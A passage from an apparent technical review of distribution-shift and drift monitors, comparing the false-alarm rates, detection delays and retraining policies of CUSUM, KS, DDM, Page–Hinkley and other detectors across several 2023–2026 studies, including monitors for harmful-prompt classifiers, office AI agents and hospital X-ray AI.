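Mixed traffic caused a larger problem. When Leong added ordinary chat, computer code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. The mixture left out any prompt that the classifier scored as probably harmful, including 62% of the creative writing, so real traffic could cause even more false alarms.

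The constructed shifts show how quickly the monitor reacts when mostly harmful prompts replace harmless ones but, as Leong points out, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. A classifier that works well gives the harmful prompts high scores, which alone changes the score distribution and triggers the alarm. One of the five shifts was also weaker than intended. It hid harmful passages inside long texts, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, which left nothing harmful in 200 of the 300 texts.

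In a separate simulation, only a fraction of the prompts shifted. The KS monitor detected the shift in at least 80% of streams once 20% of the prompts shifted. A CUSUM needed only 4% to do the same, although detection then took about 930 prompts. When 12% of the prompts shifted, the CUSUM detected every shift, after 88 prompts on average, while the KS monitor detected 55% of them, after an average of 1,421. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 6% for the CUSUM and 8% for the KS monitor.

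This is the study's main evidence on a running-extreme monitor, and it favours CUSUM for small, lasting shifts. However, the scores came from an artificial normal distribution. Under mixed traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate was 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

The study also shows why monitors should be compared using equal amounts of reference data. An earlier version reported that a betting monitor was better than the KS monitor at detecting weak shifts. When 30% of the prompts shifted, the betting monitor detected all 10 shifts and the KS monitor detected 4. But the betting monitor had 500 reference scores and the KS monitor had 100. With the same 500 scores, the KS monitor also detected all 10 shifts, and it needed an average of 72 prompts to detect them, compared with 123 for the betting monitor. Leong withdrew the original claim.

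### Daily batches and image windows

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features. Each day, five detectors compared a new batch of 50 to 500 records with a fixed reference, so this study didn't test a running-extreme monitor either. In the null runs, the batches came from the same distribution as the reference. Singh repeated each run five times.

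The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 with batches of 100 and on 1.6 with batches of 200. The index sorts values into ten bins and adds up (p − q)·ln(p/q) over the bins, where p and q are a bin's shares of the batch and the reference data. When the distribution hasn't changed, the sum averages about 9/n for a batch of n. For a batch of 50 that is 0.18, just below the usual threshold of 0.2, so chance alone often pushes a feature over it. With a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate therefore depends on the batch size.

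The results for the statistical tests are less reliable. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction for the number of features substantially reduced false alarms but made the tests less sensitive. But for all three tests that used the correction, the tables give identical false-alarm counts with and without it, at every batch size.

The counts are also too low for the stated threshold. The KS test's reported averages are between 0 and 0.4, but one test a day at the 5% level would give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and testing 14 independent features would give about 15.

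Singh also gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. Averaged over the batch sizes, the KS test raised 0.22 false alarms per 30 days, close to the 0.21 expected from a single test at 0.007. Perhaps both sets of results came from applying the stricter threshold to one feature. In any case, the tables do not show the correction's benefits or drawbacks.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested three open-source libraries for detecting shift on aerial photographs. They trained image classifiers on one collection of photographs and used two others as new data. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections, so the shift was harmful. Eight of the libraries' methods compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 images with a reference, and they generally flagged a larger share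 of the shifted windows when the windows were larger.

The study gives no false-alarm rate for these windowed methods. A detector that flagged every window would have had a perfect detection rate, so these rates can't show which method is best.

The reported processing times also leave out the time needed to fill a window. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs 64 seconds to fill the largest window, however fast the calculation is. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that this wait matters in practice but exclude it because it depends on the application.

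The study measured false alarms for methods that judge each image separately. At thresholds that caught 95% of the shifted images, six of these methods also flagged between 83% and 88% of the normal ones. The scores from these methods might still be useful in a monitor that accumulates evidence over many images, but the study did not test one.

### Benchmarks of running-extreme monitors

DDM, CUSUM and the Page–Hinkley test appear in many benchmarks, usually alongside ADWIN, which splits a window of recent data and compares the averages of the two parts. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) show how much the results depend on the model whose errors the detectors monitor. On one artificial stream with gradual changes, they paired the detectors with a naive Bayes classifier, a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that learns from a stream) and an adaptive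 version of that tree.

| Classifier | Observations between false alarms, DDM | Observations between false alarms, CUSUM | Better overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 238,456 | 91,195 | DDM |
| Hoeffding tree | 1,408 | 70,801 | CUSUM |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 23,130 | 28,891 | CUSUM |

At the same settings, DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often with the Hoeffding tree as with naive Bayes. A published false-alarm rate for DDM therefore applies only to the model and stream it was measured on.

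Iovine and colleagues propose common rules for scoring alarms. The first alarm within a fixed period after a change counts as a true detection, later alarms in that period are repeats, and alarms at any other time are false. The overall score is the product of three numbers: the share of changes detected, the share of non-repeated alarms that are true, and one minus the delay as a fraction of the period.

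This score can hide the trade-off between detecting changes and avoiding false alarms. A monitor that detects 80% of changes, with half its alarms false, gets the same score (0.28) as one that detects 40% with no false alarms, if both have a delay of 30% of the period.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often the stream changes. Suppose a monitor detects every change and raises one false alarm per 10,000 observations. If changes come every 1,000 observations, 9% of its alarms are false. If they come every 100,000, 91% are false.

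In their main comparison, Iovine and colleagues ran ten detectors at their default settings on 16 datasets, using a simple classifier of their own design. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow to detect shifts, while ADWIN was fast but raised more false alarms. Differences in the detectors' margins alone could produce this pattern, so the rankings do not show which detector would be best if all had the same false-alarm rate.

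*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tunes the detectors' settings to maximise the F1 score, which combines the share of changes detected with the share of alarms that are correct. This does not equalise false alarms across detectors. The test data come from seven real datasets, shuffled to remove existing changes before one is inserted at a random point. Shuffling also removes the correlations over time that cause many false alarms in practice.

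One detector, based on a geometric moving average, found nearly every change and had the best average rank for one kind of gradual change, but only 7–8% of its alarms for gradual changes were correct. The periods in which an alarm counted as correct covered about 11% of the data on average, so alarms at random times would have been correct about as often. The paper describes the detector as overly sensitive.

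Page–Hinkley ranked near the bottom even after tuning, and the paper suggests that it has fundamental limitations. The choice of settings may partly explain the low ranking. The usual implementation multiplies the running total by a forgetting factor before adding each new term. When errors are recorded as zeros and ones, a factor of 0.9 keeps the total below 10, and a factor of 0.99 makes it level off at about 20 if the error rate rises by 20 percentage points. The lowest threshold in the search was 30, and three of the six forgetting factors were 0.9 or lower, so many of the settings could never have raised an alarm.

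Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, comes closest to a comparison at equal false-alarm rates. The streams had 20,000 observations with a change in the middle, plus null streams without one, and Oda used ten random seeds for each kind. At its default settings, DDM raised an alarm on 80% of the null streams. Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on a separate set of null streams:

- **DDM and EDDM** had no such setting among those tested.
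- **Page–Hinkley** had one, but it missed every change on SEA, an artificial dataset in which a decision threshold moves.
- **ADWIN** still missed 60% of the SEA changes.

Oda's own monitor, a windowed comparison, had no false alarms and no misses, with delays of 500 to 1,650 observations. The test is a useful warning about DDM, but it covers only one extreme point on the trade-off curve. An operator who can accept an occasional false alarm might prefer Page–Hinkley, which took 90 to 690 observations at its default settings and missed 5% of changes. The test was also small, and Oda notes that no false alarms in 40 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%.

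Settings chosen on a few null streams may not work on others. Oda also tested a version of WATCH, the weighted conformal monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs. It detected strong changes within 34 to 51 observations, much faster than Oda's own monitor. But on two of five new null streams, it raised an alarm at every threshold tested.

### Retraining without an alarm

When an alarm only triggers retraining, the natural baseline is retraining on a fixed schedule. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compared the two on 11 data streams. Periodically retrained random forests (collections of decision trees) had median accuracy ranks of 3 and 4 among the 22 methods tested. A Hoeffding tree that reset after DDM alarms ranked 9, and a naive Bayes classifier with DDM ranked 14.

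Much of this gap comes from the classifier. Another kind of random forest, which does use drift detectors, had the best median rank. When both methods used naive Bayes, resetting on a schedule was more accurate than resetting after DDM alarms on 9 of the 11 streams, but with Hoeffding trees it was more accurate on only 4. Scheduled resets did especially badly on two streams of insect data, where resetting every 60 observations left the models little to learn from.

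On one stream, the most accurate method predicted that each label would match the previous one. Frequent retraining can improve accuracy on such a stream, as on the electricity data, even when the distribution has not changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore do not count better accuracy as proof that an alarm was correct.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, gave each policy a limited number of retrainings and accounted for the time to train and deploy a new model. For models that did not learn between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat ADWIN and an error threshold by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points on artificial data with sudden or gradual changes. The two monitors beat the schedule only when the stream alternated between old and new conditions. When the models learned from every observation, no policy was meaningfully better than never retraining.

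Neither monitor used a running extreme. The error threshold triggered retraining when the error rate over 200 predictions exceeded 27%. The normal rate was 23.8%, and an average of 200 predictions has a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. As a result, false alarms used up most of the retrainings before the change. ADWIN, by contrast, missed gradual changes and left much of its budget unused.

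Results from other fields are mixed. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023) found that retraining on a schedule was generally better than retraining after alarms for detecting faults in computer systems. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found little difference between the two. In *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023), retraining after alarms reduced performance by 2.3% on average but required far fewer retrainings.

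The main advantage of an alarm may therefore be lower cost, which delay and false-alarm rates do not measure. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) similarly criticizes researchers for judging detectors by these two measures instead of by the value of the response. A fixed schedule also can't replace a monitor meant to tell a person that something has changed.

### Monitors in offices and hospitals

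Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, tested a monitor for AI agents on simulations and on two weeks of logs from an office assistant. The monitor compares current measurements with moving averages rather than a running extreme. In ten simulated runs where agents strayed from their goal, it took 5.6 seconds to react and had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, compared with 12.3 seconds and 4.5% for fixed thresholds.

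A smaller margin alone can't improve both figures. However, the paper is inconsistent about the size of the improvement. These figures imply a gain of 6.7 seconds, but the text gives a range of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all types of anomaly.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, installed a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts in Britain and ran two commercial AI products on stored chest X-rays. For each finding, such as a particular abnormality, they used one CUSUM, a running-extreme monitor, to detect a doubling of the odds that the AI would report it, and another to detect a halving.

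The CUSUM adjusts for each patient's age and sex. If the expected chance of a positive result is p, a positive result adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the evidence for a doubling of the odds, and a negative one subtracts ln(1 + p). For a patient with an expected chance of 10%, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. At 40%, a positive result adds 0.36, because it is less surprising.

Luis and colleagues set each margin with 5,000 simulated null runs, so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. This is sound for a single chart, but with ten findings and two directions, 20 independent charts would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The AI's outputs were stable for most findings, and the few alarms could have been due to chance, a different mix of patients or a real change in the AI's behaviour.

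The study shows that hospitals can run such a monitor, but it could not measure detection delay or the share of changes missed, because the X-rays contained no change at a known time. The CUSUM results cover only one of the two trusts, because the platform had already deleted the other's raw data under its 30-day retention limit. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.
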